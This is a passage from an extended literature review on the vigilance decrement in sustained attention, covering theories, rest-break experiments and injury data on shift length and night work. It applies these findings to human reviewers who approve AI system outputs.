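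A problem with such comparisons is that the two-task condition usually has different stimuli as well. Luna and colleagues avoided this by showing every group the same arrows and counters and changing only the instructions. Groups of 24 students watched for a misplaced arrow, stopped a counter as quickly as they could, or did both. Detection of misplaced arrows declined clearly when people had only that task, but not when they had two. It also declined in an earlier experiment in which people had three tasks. Mental fatigue grew most among those who only watched for the arrow.

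On the depletion account, the lightest version of the task should have been the least tiring. The evidence against that account here is modest, because the effect was barely larger than the smallest that groups of this size could reliably detect, and the three-task data came from a separate experiment. Hemmerich and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, report that the benefit of a moderate load does not always replicate. Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that capacity itself grows with the demands of the task, so an easy task draws on little of it. This explains why performance can decline faster on easy tasks, but an account in which capacity expands when needed can fit nearly any result.

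Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, list the effects of motivation alongside the easy-task results as a reason to doubt strict depletion. In an experiment from their laboratory, people who had the prospect of a reward throughout the task had fewer lapses and showed no decline over time. If their capacity had run out, the prospect of a reward should not have restored it. Supporters of depletion can reply that people keep some capacity in reserve for when it matters. A 2019 study by Reteig and colleagues is consistent with this, because its reward improved performance only briefly.

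The critics mainly complain that nobody has said what the resource is. Some equated it with willpower, which social psychologists had described as a general strength that any act of self-control wears down. Helton and Russell (2015) rejected this and said the theory concerns specific executive processing resources, meaning the capacity for deliberate, controlled thought. This narrower claim lets depletion theorists set aside failures of the willpower research, but it provides no way to measure the resource separately from the performance it is supposed to explain. Blood flow, the best candidate for such a measure, did not change in the 12-minute task.

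### Underload and the task of pressing for everything but 3

Robertson and colleagues took the opposite view in 1997, arguing that repetitive work becomes routine and people go on responding without applying effort, a state others called mindlessness. They drew on earlier work by Shallice, who thought that a supervisory system in the mind keeps behaviour directed at a goal but loses control of it when signals are far apart.

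To study inattention, Robertson and colleagues reversed the usual vigilance task. In their Sustained Attention to Response Task, or SART, people see a series of digits and press a key for every digit except 3. Pressing becomes a habit, so people have to notice each 3 and stop themselves. The researchers took each failure to stop as a moment of inattention. People who describe themselves as absent-minded in daily life made more of these errors. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports that when researchers also interrupt the task to ask what people are thinking about, errors and reports of unrelated thoughts typically both increase as the task goes on.

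Approving an AI system's actions is more like the SART than like watching a radar screen, because the reviewer clicks "approve" for almost every item and has to hold back on the rare bad one. A reviewer who responds out of habit can therefore approve a bad action.

Grier and colleagues tested the mindlessness account by giving half of their inspectors the reversed version, in which they pressed a key for each good part and held back for a damaged one. If this version makes people mindless, they should find it less demanding and think about it less. But these inspectors rated their workload and stress almost the same as the others did, and their worries about performance rose about as much. Detection declined less in the reversed version than in the standard one, and the habit of pressing did not lead inspectors to miss more damaged parts. However, they rejected 15.8% of good parts by failing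 to press, compared with 3.0% in the standard version.

The workload comparison had only 16 people in each version, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Worry about performance is also consistent with a wandering mind, since people who notice that they have drifted off may well start to worry about it. The finding on absent-minded people is also less secure than it first seemed, because Grubb and colleagues had reported in 1994 that such people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task, though they found it more demanding.

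### Speed or inattention?

An error on the SART may mean only that a person pressed too fast. For example, someone who needs 400 milliseconds to recognise a 3 but has settled into pressing after 350 will press for nearly every 3, even while paying full attention. Grier and colleagues suggested a related explanation for their high false-alarm rate. The urge to press and the instruction to hold back interfere with each other, so people sometimes held back when they should have pressed.

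*Natural scene stimuli and lapses of sustained attention* describes a version of the SART that uses photographs instead of digits. Its 25 participants said they were engaged and found the task demanding, yet they did worse than brain-injured patients had done on the digit version in earlier studies. Healthy volunteers are unlikely to have been more mindless than those patients. A photograph takes longer to recognise than a digit, so a person who keeps pressing at the same pace has less time to hold back a press. In a companion experiment in the same work, detection still declined when the pictures varied and did not repeat, which is hard to explain if repetition causes the decline.

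Speed does not explain everything. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* accepts that the SART's quick pace sets it apart from slower reaction-time tasks, but cites an experiment by Seli and colleagues in which two versions of the SART had a similar pace and people still differed in how often their minds wandered on purpose. Both explanations can be true, because someone whose mind has wandered may press faster. In self-paced review, if an organisation's logs show approval times getting shorter during a shift while the items stay the same length, reviewers are probably deciding before they have finished reading, whatever the reason.

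### Wandering minds, low arousal and boredom

According to mind-wandering accounts, people shift their attention from a dull task to their own thoughts, sometimes deliberately. Esterman and Rothlein write that intentional mind-wandering becomes less common as a task gets harder, while unintentional mind-wandering becomes more common, although not every study finds this. More demanding work might therefore help a reviewer who daydreams because they have decided a batch of answers is safe, but harm one who keeps losing track of a difficult transcript.

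Arousal is a more physical explanation for the decline. The locus coeruleus, a small region in the brainstem, releases norepinephrine, a chemical that helps the brain respond strongly to relevant events. Performance suffers when activity there is too low, which leaves people drowsy, or too high, which leaves them distractible. Pupil size gives a rough measure of this activity. Unsworth and colleagues found that people's pupils were small just before they reported mind-wandering and large just before they reported distraction by something around them. People responded slowly in both states. In another experiment, the threat of an electric shock raised people's arousal, and their attention improved.

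Studies of stimulants have had mixed results. Warm and colleagues reported that caffeine improved detection in the 12-minute letter task. Sanchis and colleagues found in 2020 that it helped people keep reacting quickly to an obvious event but did not reduce the decline in detecting rare signals. Low arousal may therefore explain slower reactions better than it explains missed signals, which matter more in review.

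Another account is that people get used to the goal itself. Just as they stop noticing a constant hum, they may stop acting on an instruction they have held in mind unchanged, so that they still know what to look for but no longer look for it. The best-known test of this idea interrupts the task with a brief diversion, so it belongs with the evidence on rest.

Boredom matters most where a person supervises a system that nearly always works. Research on automated driving distinguishes active fatigue, which comes from having too much to do, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little. Studies have repeatedly found that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events as a journey goes on. *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues, 2008) describes two possible explanations for such a decline. Either the supervisory attentional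 system withdraws because too little work leaves people underaroused, or people become unable to sustain the effort. Both lead to slower responses and more errors, so performance alone cannot show which has happened.

### Capacity that stays constant but goes elsewhere

The simplest way to reconcile overload with underload is to place them at the two ends of one scale, with the best performance somewhere in the middle. Luna and colleagues' finding that two tasks were better than one or three fits this well. But the best level of demand depends on the person and the task, and unless researchers predict it in advance, they can explain any result by calling the task too demanding or not demanding enough.

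Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed a more specific account in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* lists the account's six claims. People have a fixed capacity, which they share between the task and unrelated thoughts. Capacity used for unrelated thoughts is not available for the task. Unrelated thought is the mind's natural state, so capacity always tends to drift towards it. Executive control has to keep capacity on the task. That control weakens with time on task. If the task does not need all of a person's capacity, their thoughts can wander without affecting performance.

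A person with 100 units of capacity might direct 90 to the task at the start and only 60 after half an hour. Performance would decline on a task that needs 80 units but not on one that needs 50, even though the person is now daydreaming a good deal. Depletion would produce the same pattern if total capacity shrank from 90 to 60, so a larger decline on harder tasks fits both accounts. They differ on whether the missing 30 units are still available. On the resource-control account they are, and a person with enough reason to concentrate could return them to the task at once.

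Some evidence supports this. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* cites several studies in which performance declined with time on task while reports of mind-wandering increased. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that the two declined together, as the theory predicts if weaker control causes the decline in vigilance. Esterman and Rothlein add evidence from brain scans that lapses coincide with more activity in the default mode network, which is active during inward thought, and less in a network that directs attention outwards. But they also found that these moment-to-moment swings are largely independent of the decline over a whole session. The scans therefore support competition between task and thought better than they support a gradual loss of control.

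A weakness of the theory is that it does not explain why control declines. Hemmerich and colleagues attribute the decline to a change of strategy, in which people put in less effort because they have adjusted to how rarely targets appear. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, describe the control mechanism as becoming fatigued. If control becomes fatigued, resource control is a depletion theory with a different resource, and a reward should help only briefly. If people are choosing to put in less effort, a reward should restore performance for as long as it lasts.

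### What else a person could be doing

In 2013, Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation for the change of strategy that does not involve a depleted resource. On their opportunity-cost account, the mind continually compares the value of the present task with that of whatever else it could be doing, mostly without awareness, and people feel the difference as effort. As a dull task loses its novelty and the alternatives look better, the task feels harder and people shift their attention toward the alternatives.

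This account explains why the same work can feel exhausting when it is boring and easy when it is interesting. It also fits Esterman and Rothlein's experiment, in which the prospect of a reward removed the decline. It predicts that a phone on the desk would make a reviewer's decline worse even if the reviewer never picked it up, because a more attractive alternative makes carrying on less worthwhile.

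The wartime radar operators are an obvious objection to the opportunity-cost account, because they were highly motivated and still missed submarines. Neither urging nor a warning of danger helped Norman Mackworth's observers. A supporter of the account could answer that importance differs from reward. An operator may care deeply about submarines, but each minute of watching an empty screen brings no reward, and an appeal to duty does not change that. This answer is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because the mind assigns the relevant value without awareness. Researchers would need to estimate that value before the session instead of inferring it from performance afterwards.

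Hancock goes further and argues that the decline comes from imposing a vigil on people at all, so laboratory experiments produce the effect they measure. Choice may play a role, since Scerbo and colleagues found in 1993 that people can do better when they control the pace of events. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines outside the laboratory, in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. These examples show that the decline is real, but most of those jobs also impose the vigil on the worker, so Hancock could still be right about its cause.

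In 2015, Christie and Schrater proposed an account of the decline that combines depletion with choice. Active nerve cells need a steady supply of glucose, and neighbouring support cells, the astrocytes, store a small reserve of it as glycogen. In their account, time on task lowers the available supply, and the brain uses the reserve only when the expected reward justifies it. This would explain why a reward can produce a short recovery, and perhaps why low blood sugar does not reliably harm sustained attention. It also specifies what the resource is chemically, which other depletion theories do not. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that glucose or glycogen causes the decline.

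### Learning how rare the signals are

Craig proposed in 1978 that observers adjust how often they report signals until their reports are about as frequent as the signals, a tendency known as probability matching. This explanation requires neither fatigue nor boredom. People usually start a session expecting more signals than they will get, often because the practice trials contained many. As the session goes on, they learn how rare signals are and report them less often.

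Matching the number of reports to the number of signals can greatly reduce detection. The observer with a d′ of 2.0 and a cut-off of 1.5 makes about 79 reports in 1,000 events that contain 20 signals. Raising the cut-off to 2.25 brings the number of reports down to 20, but the hit rate falls from 69% to 40%, although the observer is as alert and as able as before. If only one event in 1,000 is a signal, matching requires a cut-off of about 3.1 and the hit rate is about 13%. Serious failures by an AI system may well be that rare, and a reviewer who matched their frequency would catch very few of them.

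This account explains why detection drops early and then levels off, since people learn most about the signal rate early in a session. It also fits Baddeley and Colquhoun's finding that observers grew more cautious, especially when signals were rare. In *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks*, Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025) gave people two vigilance tasks with a complex decision task in between. The hit rate fell in both, as it would with fatigue. But people also responded faster and correctly rejected more non-signals, which fatigue should not cause. Carson and colleagues attribute the growing tendency to answer "no signal" to a mixture of fatigue, learning and failures of memory.

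Matching cannot be the whole explanation, because it concerns only the criterion and does not account for the increase in lapses that the psychometric-curve studies found. In most real work, nobody tells observers how many signals they missed, so they can match their reports only to the number they think they saw. Mackworth's warning to expect more signals also had no effect, although being told about a rate has a weaker effect than experiencing it.

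If reviewers miss problems because they have learned that problems are rare, adding test problems might help, because they would then see more problems. Rest and more interesting work, the remedies that follow from the other accounts, will not help.

### From words to models

*A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes resource depletion as the most popular account and as "at best a qualitative and vague model", and proposes a computational model instead. A model written as a program must specify how much each process changes and when, so its predictions about a particular task can be tested and found wrong, which is seldom possible with a verbal theory.

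One family of such models relies on microlapses, very brief breaks in effortful thought. The simulated person works in short cycles, and each cycle has some chance of passing without a useful step. An occasional missed cycle has little effect, but a run of them looks like a lapse. If cycles last 50 milliseconds and half of them fail, the chance that ten given cycles in a row all fail, leaving a half-second gap, is about 0.1%. If 80% of them fail, the chance is about 11%. A moderate increase in small failures can therefore cause a large increase in noticeable lapses.

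Veksler and Gunzelmann used microlapses in 2018 to model the decline in a simple reaction-time test. Curley and Morris, in *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task*, extended the approach to two vigilance tasks that differ in memory load, the distinction the depletion account has relied on since the 1970s. A microlapse model can connect either fatigue or lack of interest to a measurable pattern of misses, but it does not settle why processing cycles begin to fail, since both could raise the failure rate.

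Other models describe the decline in terms of decisions. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* fitted a model in which attentive observers compare each event with two cut-offs and inattentive ones guess. It attributed the fall in detection to a stricter criterion, more lapses and a change in how people guess, in line with the earlier work on psychometric curves. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) proposes that attentional effort varies over time with what observers infer about their situation. If so, Craig's learning process may affect how hard people look as well as how readily they report, and a single mechanism could produce both the stricter criterion and the lapses.

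### Is perfect vigilance impossible?

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that all such theories describe limits that nobody can overcome. They define perfect vigilance as absolute, uninterrupted awareness of the environment and claim that it is impossible in theory as well as in practice. They base this on several findings about the brain and attention. Attention works in pulses, with better and worse moments several times a second. The brain networks that direct attention outwards fluctuate, and the default mode network has other functions, such as consolidating memories. Some nerve cells need periodic recovery, and people have to refresh their goals from time to time. Brief lapses also become more frequent with time on task, even in people who are fully awake.

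Sharpe and Tyndall consider several apparent counterexamples, including US Army Rangers, Buddhist monks and people who take the stimulant modafinil, all of whom can sustain attention unusually well. They argue that these people manage their attention better but still have limits, and that even elite performers fluctuate when researchers look closely.

The conclusion is right by their definition, since a single missed moment makes vigilance imperfect, but it applies much less to a working reviewer. If attention pulses four to eight times a second, a warning that stays on screen for two seconds spans 8 to 16 pulses, and a dip in any one of them does no harm. The letters shown for 40 milliseconds in Warm's short task could fall entirely within a dip, but few things that reviewers of AI output look for disappear that quickly.

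Attention can also be imperfect without declining. Someone who lapses on 5% of items in both the first hour and the fourth shows no vigilance decrement. Esterman and Rothlein found that momentary fluctuations in attention are largely independent of the decline, which suggests that the two need separate explanations. Much of Sharpe and Tyndall's neural evidence concerns the fluctuations.

The evidence is mixed for their claim that performance declines rapidly whatever a person's expertise or motivation. They support the point about expertise with their own studies of lifeguards, whose detection of drowning swimmers dropped significantly within ten minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience. But the experiment in which the prospect of a reward removed the decline is evidence against the point about motivation. An organisation can safely accept their more modest argument that it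 should never plan for a reviewer who catches everything, but it would still have to measure how much worse its reviewers get over a shift.

### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to the same predictions for some changes to the work and different predictions for others. Speeding up the work is a poor way to distinguish depletion from resource control, because both predict a worse decline. Offering a reward is a better test. If it restores detection for only a few minutes, capacity has probably run down, but if detection stays high for as long as the reward lasts, people were probably withholding effort. Researchers can distinguish depletion from underload by making the work duller and easier, provided they don't change how hard the signals are to see. The predictions in the table follow from each account's mechanism, and experiments have tested some of them far more than others.

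| Account | Work gets faster | Work gets duller | Work becomes more rewarding | Something interrupts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Larger decline, because capacity has less time to recover | Smaller decline if the work is also easier | Brief improvement at most | Recovery if the interruption is restful, little or none if it is demanding |
| Underload | Smaller decline, unless responding becomes a habit | Larger decline | Smaller decline if the reward makes the work more engaging | Recovery after any real change, even a demanding one |
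| Resource control | Larger decline, because the task can spare less attention | More mind-wandering, but more misses only if the task needs the lost attention | Smaller decline for as long as the reward lasts, if people were choosing to make less effort | Recovery if the interruption renews control over attention |
| Opportunity cost | Little change, unless the pace makes the work less pleasant | Larger decline, because the alternatives look better | Smaller decline, or none | Recovery if people return with fresh interest, little if the break reminds them of something better |
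| Probability matching | Same final hit rate, but observers reach it sooner | No change if signals stay as common | Fewer misses but more false alarms, if the reward is for catching signals | No recovery, unless people meet more signals during the interruption |

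## What breaks restore and what long shifts add

At 5.30 a.m., a reviewer who started at 10 p.m. may have come back from a break only 20 minutes ago, but she is also seven and a half hours into her shift and awake when her body expects to be asleep. The time since her last break, her hours on duty and the time of night could each affect how many problems she misses. A short break resets only the first of these, and only sleep makes up for a lost night.

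Nearly all laboratory experiments on rest concern the minutes since the last break. Evidence on hours on duty and time of day comes mainly from injury and accident records, which provide much less information about missed signals.

### Watches with a rest between them

In Norman Mackworth's clock experiment, a half-hour rest restored detection for the whole of the next half-hour watch. He did not test whether the effect lasted longer. Alternating half hours of watch and rest is expensive because it needs two people for every post.

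Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tested rest breaks with National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth and watched a ring of 20 small red lamps that lit up one after another, four a second. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. Forty trainees watched for three half-hour periods with 24 signals an hour. Half worked straight through, while the others left the booth for ten minutes after the first and second periods. Detection fell markedly and stayed low among those who worked straight through, but remained high and almost constant among those who had breaks. A repeat with 40 trainees and only 6 signals an hour gave the same pattern, and in both experiments the difference between the groups was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

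At the lower rate, each trainee had only three signals in half an hour, so a group of 20 had 60. "Almost constant" also refers to half-hour averages. If detection fell during each half hour and each break restored it, the three averages would still be about equal. So the experiments show that the decline did not carry over from one block to the next, but detection may still have fallen within each block. The breaks had no clear effect on how quickly trainees responded.

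Bergum and Lehr later extended the session to 150 minutes, with four ten-minute breaks for some groups. They combined the breaks with visits from a master sergeant, a partner in the booth, or both. Detection declined only slightly in every group. Supervised pairs without breaks did best and supervised individuals with breaks did worst, but the differences could be due to chance, and the pairs had the advantage of being scored jointly. Since no group worked alone without breaks or supervision, we can't tell how much the breaks contributed. The results suggest that a second person can provide some of the benefit of a rest.

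### Interruptions that are not rests

Mackworth also found that a telephone message in the middle of a watch improved detection. The improvement lasted about half an hour, according to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an unsigned summary of early papers in the field. Mackworth thought that pressing the key was a conditioned response that fades when nothing confirms it was correct, and that a surprise briefly restores the response. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, say instead that in the telephone condition, the extra duty of listening for a call made detection worse. Both descriptions could be right if waiting for a call takes attention away from the clock and receiving one renews it.

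In 1958, Jenkins tested very short, regular interruptions. His observers pressed a button whenever a light flashed and also watched a clock like Mackworth's for double steps. *The vigilance decrement* reports that observers who worked without interruption detected fewer double steps and responded to flashes more slowly as time went on. Both changes were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, which took up about a tenth of the session. Because the next interruption always came within five minutes, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit of a single one lasts.

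McCormack reported in the same year that response times lengthened during a vigil of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. They improved more after a longer interruption. This is some evidence, limited to response speed, that the length of a break matters.

Some interruptions do not improve detection. In a 135-minute session at Fort Bliss, some trainees had to switch off a loud tone six times an hour while they watched the lamps. Others had to respond to extra lights that were easy to tell apart from real signals. On average, both groups detected slightly fewer real signals than trainees who had neither addition. The tones and lights may have become part of a monotonous job, whereas Mackworth's telephone message was unexpected.

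Ariga and Lleras made the best-known case for brief diversions in 2011. Their observers did a visual vigilance task while remembering some digits. Performance declined steeply when they had to recall the digits only at the end, but not when they had to recall them now and then during the task. Ariga and Lleras took this as support for the idea that people get used to a task's goal, and concluded that putting the goal aside briefly makes it fresh again. Depletion would not predict this benefit, because recalling digits takes mental effort. Helton and Russell disputed Ariga and Lleras's argument in a 2012 paper, "Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused".

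### Rest compared with a change of task

Helton and Russell's *Rest is best* (2015) compared resting with doing something else. Students watched a small oval that flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds. They had to press the space bar when it appeared 25 mm from the centre but not when it appeared 20 mm away. About one oval in five was a target. The task is hard enough that performance declines within minutes, so the session could be short.

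In the larger of two experiments, 521 students did the task for three and a half minutes, had a 1.76-minute interruption, and then did the task for another 1.76 minutes. Before the interruption, the sensitivity measure A′ had dropped from 0.900 to 0.865 and response times had lengthened from 505 to 554 milliseconds. The table shows how each kind of interruption changed performance between the blocks just before and just after it.

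| What filled the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown on the screen | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters and matching them | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching a stream of letters for an O | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on with the ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

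Rest raised A′ to 0.913, slightly above the students' starting level, but recovered only about a quarter of the speed they had lost. In 1966 Buck concluded from the early literature that slower responses and fewer detections reflect the same psychological change. If so, it's odd that a short rest restored accuracy so much better than speed. An organisation that judges a break by whether its reviewers speed up again may therefore underestimate how much the break improved their accuracy.

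The other tasks helped less than rest, and their benefit varied between experiments. Switching to the letter-watching task gave about half the benefit of rest in the larger experiment, but almost no benefit in a smaller one with 266 students and shorter blocks. In the smaller experiment, A′ fell by 0.024 among students who switched to letters and by 0.025 among those who carried on with the ovals. If this applies to reviewers, moving them from one queue of AI output to another is not a substitute for a break.

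Helton and Russell tested only one block after the interruption, so we can't tell how long the benefit of a two-minute rest lasted. A′ does not isolate sensitivity, so the rest may have made students more willing to report targets or less prone to lapses, rather than better at distinguishing targets from non-targets.

The students may also have benefited from knowing how much of their break was left, which a message told them every 20 seconds. Helton and Russell argue that a break of unknown length is itself a vigilance task, since people have to keep watching for the main task to restart. They suggest that this is why some experiments, such as one by Lim and colleagues in 2013, found that breaks do not always help. A reviewer who spends her break waiting for a chat message to call her back may benefit less for the same reason.

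### What recovery implies about the cause

Helton and Russell think their results support resource depletion. They predicted that rest would help most and carrying on least. Of the three tasks in between, they expected the letter-memory task to help most, because it shares the least with watching ovals. They didn't predict an order for the other two, so two of the 120 possible orders fit the prediction. The results for A′ and for response time each followed one of those two orders, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time if every order were equally likely.

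The test was easier to pass than this suggests. Many accounts predict that rest will help most and carrying on least. With those two places fixed, only six orders of the other three tasks are left. Two of the six match, so a match would occur by chance one time in three. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that particular mental resources run out. It is stronger evidence against underload, because a countdown on a screen is hardly more stimulating than a memory game, yet the students recovered more from the countdown.

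Two other results from Fort Bliss are harder to explain by depletion alone. Twenty trainees knew that their watch would last 135 minutes and had timepieces to track it. Their detections rose by 18 percent between the fourth and the last of five periods, without any rest, while a group that did not know the length showed no such improvement. Trainees whose capacity had run out could not have improved, so they must have had some in reserve or been making less effort than they could.

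In the other experiment, trainees gained 20 cents for each signal they caught and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. They did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes of an hour-long watch, but no better after that. When the payments stopped, they did worse than trainees who had never received them. A depletion account predicts the short-lived benefit. The drop after the payments ended looks more like a loss of motivation, and Bergum and Lehr favoured a motivational explanation of their results in general.

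Recovery after an uneventful rest also counts against the idea that detection declines only because observers learn how rare signals are, since they learn nothing about signals while resting. Rest could still change their criterion, meaning how willing they are to report a signal. Broadbent suspected in 1961 that rest restores detection this way rather than by sharpening sensitivity. The Fort Bliss experiments cannot test this, because Bergum and Lehr reported correct detections but not false alarms. If Broadbent was right, reviewers who have just had a break will catch more problems and also flag more harmless items.

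The findings fit best with a mixture of causes. Some of the decline seems to come from fatigue that rest relieves, and some from a loss of effort or attention that a surprise, a memory task or the approaching end of the watch can reverse. The balance between these causes matters much less for deciding when to schedule breaks than for deciding whether to make the work easier or more varied.

### Accidents after a break

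Accident researchers have also studied the effects of time at work, but their data cover injuries, mostly in industrial jobs, rather than missed signals. A tired worker who cuts a hand may have lost concentration, but sore muscles, a worn tool or a careless co-worker may also have contributed.

*Rest breaks and accident risk* (Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald, 2003) examined three years of accident records from a large engineering company where people worked in two-hour stretches. An accident was 2.08 times as likely in the last half hour of a stretch as in the first (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). Risk returned nearly to its starting level after each break, whether the break lasted 10, 15 or 45 minutes, and it rose in much the same way in all three stretches of the shift.

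Three years later, *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk* (Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues, 2006) failed to replicate the steady rise. The study covered 4,645 injury reports collected over a year from about 4,250 shift workers at two engineering sites. Nine in ten injuries were minor, such as bruises. Risk rose from the first to the second half hour after a break and then mostly levelled off. Among workers on a moving production line, it fell in the third half hour.

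They found a similar pattern among 407 patients with hand injuries from many kinds of work, although the initial rise was steeper. Those figures are less reliable because the researchers counted injuries in each half hour without knowing how many people were still working without a break. If some had already stopped, the counts would understate the risk in the later half hours.

Tucker and colleagues suggest that the steady rise in the earlier study came from unusually constrained work, in which machines set the pace and workers repeated a fixed routine. Workers in the later study had more freedom. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the plants also differed in morale and equipment.

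The rate at which train drivers pass signals at danger is the closest of these measures to a missed signal. Spencer reported in 2005 that this rate rose steadily for the first 90 minutes of driving and then levelled off. Detection in the laboratory usually declines faster, within about half an hour.

Across three studies, which found a mix of level and rising trends, the average injury risk after 90 to 119 minutes of work was 1.62 times the risk in the first half hour. The interval ran from 1.00 to 2.62, so the risk may not have risen at all or may have well over doubled. In the three classic laboratory curves, the chance of missing a signal rose to between 1.5 and 1.75 times its starting value. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the accident figures are no reason to expect a much larger effect in real work than in the laboratory.

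### Hours on duty

The best estimates for long shifts also come from injury data. Risk rises substantially after the ninth hour on duty. In a pooled analysis of three studies, injury risk was 1.34 times as high on shifts longer than 12 hours as on shorter ones (interval 1.04 to 1.51).

An average for the whole shift understates the risk in the last hours. If the ratio compares risk per hour worked, and risk stays level for the first nine hours of a 12-hour shift, the total risk is 12 × 1.34, or about 16.1 times the risk of a single early hour. The first nine hours account for 9 of this, which leaves about 7.1 for the last three, or about 2.4 times the early risk in each. The ends of the confidence interval give ratios of about 1.2 and 3.0 for those last hours. This rough calculation shows that a modest average increase can come from a large increase in the hours that a manager is thinking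 of adding.

Accident records may understate the risk at the end of a shift. At one of the two sites that Tucker and colleagues studied in 2006, reported injuries dropped sharply in the last half hour of the shift. They attribute this mainly to workers not wanting to spend their own time filling in forms about minor injuries. People who work long shifts may also do different jobs from people who work short ones, which could bias comparisons between them in either direction.

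Very few laboratory studies last as long as a working day. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one by Warm and colleagues, in which people worked 12 hours a day for three days. They did four one-hour vigilance tasks a day, with data entry in between, and reported more drowsiness, strain and fatigue as the day and the week went on. The increase was greatest for people who had to compare events with a remembered standard and also had a lot of data entry. The chapter suggests that they kept up their performance on the memory task by making more effort, which made them more tired. If so, counting missed signals would not show the effects of a long day until people could no longer compensate for them.

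The same chapter describes soldiers who stood simulated sentry duty for three hours and became slower to detect pop-up targets. Johnson and McMenemy, who ran the study, recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Their result is sometimes relevant to discussions of long shifts, but it can't separate the effect of hours on duty from the effect of time since a break, because the two were the same for these soldiers.

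Breaks and shift length also interact. In the pooled injury data, risk was highest when breaks were infrequent or shorter than 30 minutes, when shifts exceeded 11 hours, and when people worked at night. The longer the breaks, the less it mattered how far apart they were. A longer break may matter more after a longer stretch of work, which could explain why ten minutes did about as well as 45 at the engineering company, where people had a break every two hours.

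### Night work and lost sleep

Across 14 studies, injury risk was 1.36 times as high on night shifts as on morning shifts, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.60. The ratio for afternoon shifts was 1.12, which could not be distinguished from equal risk. However, Tucker and colleagues found no overall difference in risk between morning, afternoon and night shifts in their 2006 engineering data.

This effect is easily mistaken for the effect of time on task. On a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., the last hours on duty are also the early morning hours, when lost sleep harms detection most. If a company's reviewers miss more problems at 5 a.m. than at 11 p.m., shortening the shift may not help the person who then has to work at 5 a.m. To tell the two effects apart, the company would have to compare reviewers working at the same time of night who started at different hours.

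Sleep loss can also greatly reduce detection. In a simulated radar task that Bergström and colleagues ran in 1973, observers detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. Few reviewers stay awake that long, so this is an extreme case rather than an estimate for a normal night shift.

### Ranges for a model

The table gives starting ranges for modelling a review shift. The recovery percentages are judgements based on the experiments above, not confidence intervals.

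| Quantity | Range | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in hit rate during an unbroken block | 10 to 20 percentage points, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 20 to 35 minutes | Moderate for brief signals at a fixed pace, weak for self-paced reading |
| Share of the loss that a rest of 10 to 30 minutes restores | 80% to 100%, lasting into the next half hour | Moderate: a few small experiments agree, but they report half-hour averages |
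| Share that a rest of about two minutes restores | 50% to 100%, for an unknown time | Weak: one laboratory, very short sessions, and a measure other than hit rate |
| Benefit of switching to other mental work for two minutes | 0% to 70% of the benefit of rest | Weak: the same laboratory, with inconsistent results |
| Extra risk per hour after the ninth hour on duty | 1.2 to 3 times | Weak: a rough calculation from three studies of injuries |
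| Extra risk on a night shift | 1.15 to 1.6 times | Moderate for injuries, weak for missed signals |

For self-paced review, the range for the fall in hit rate should extend down to zero, because the reviewer can reread an item. In a model of missed signals, the ranges for the late-hour and night-shift ratios should extend down to 1, because those ratios come from injury data.

How often reviewers need breaks depends on how fast their detection declines. If it reaches its lowest level after 35 minutes, a reviewer who has a break every two hours spends 85 minutes of each block at that level. Breaks every half hour would avoid most of that, and the 20-minute limit on X-ray screening at European airports is even shorter. If detection falls as slowly as train drivers' errors increase, a break every hour would be enough to avoid the worst of the decline.

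A modeller also has to avoid counting the same effect twice. The rise in accidents with time since the last break and the fall in detection during a block may be two measures of one decline, so a model should include only one. Multiplying the ratios for late hours and night shifts may also double-count, because some of the long shifts in the injury data were probably night shifts. Multiplying the central estimates gives 2.4 × 1.36, or about 3.3, which would put the miss probability above 100% for a reviewer who misses 35% of problems when fresh.

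## Trained screeners at work: X-ray images and mammograms

Regulators have already based working rules on the laboratory finding. Under a 2015 EU regulation, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They then take a ten-minute break or move to another post at the checkpoint. Officers in the United States screen for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. English guidance for cervical screening laboratories calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

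The airport limits do not seem to come from studies of airports. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites an airport security expert who thought the European limit probably came from vigilance experiments. Speed and colleagues studied the American limit at Sandia National Laboratories but could not establish its origin.

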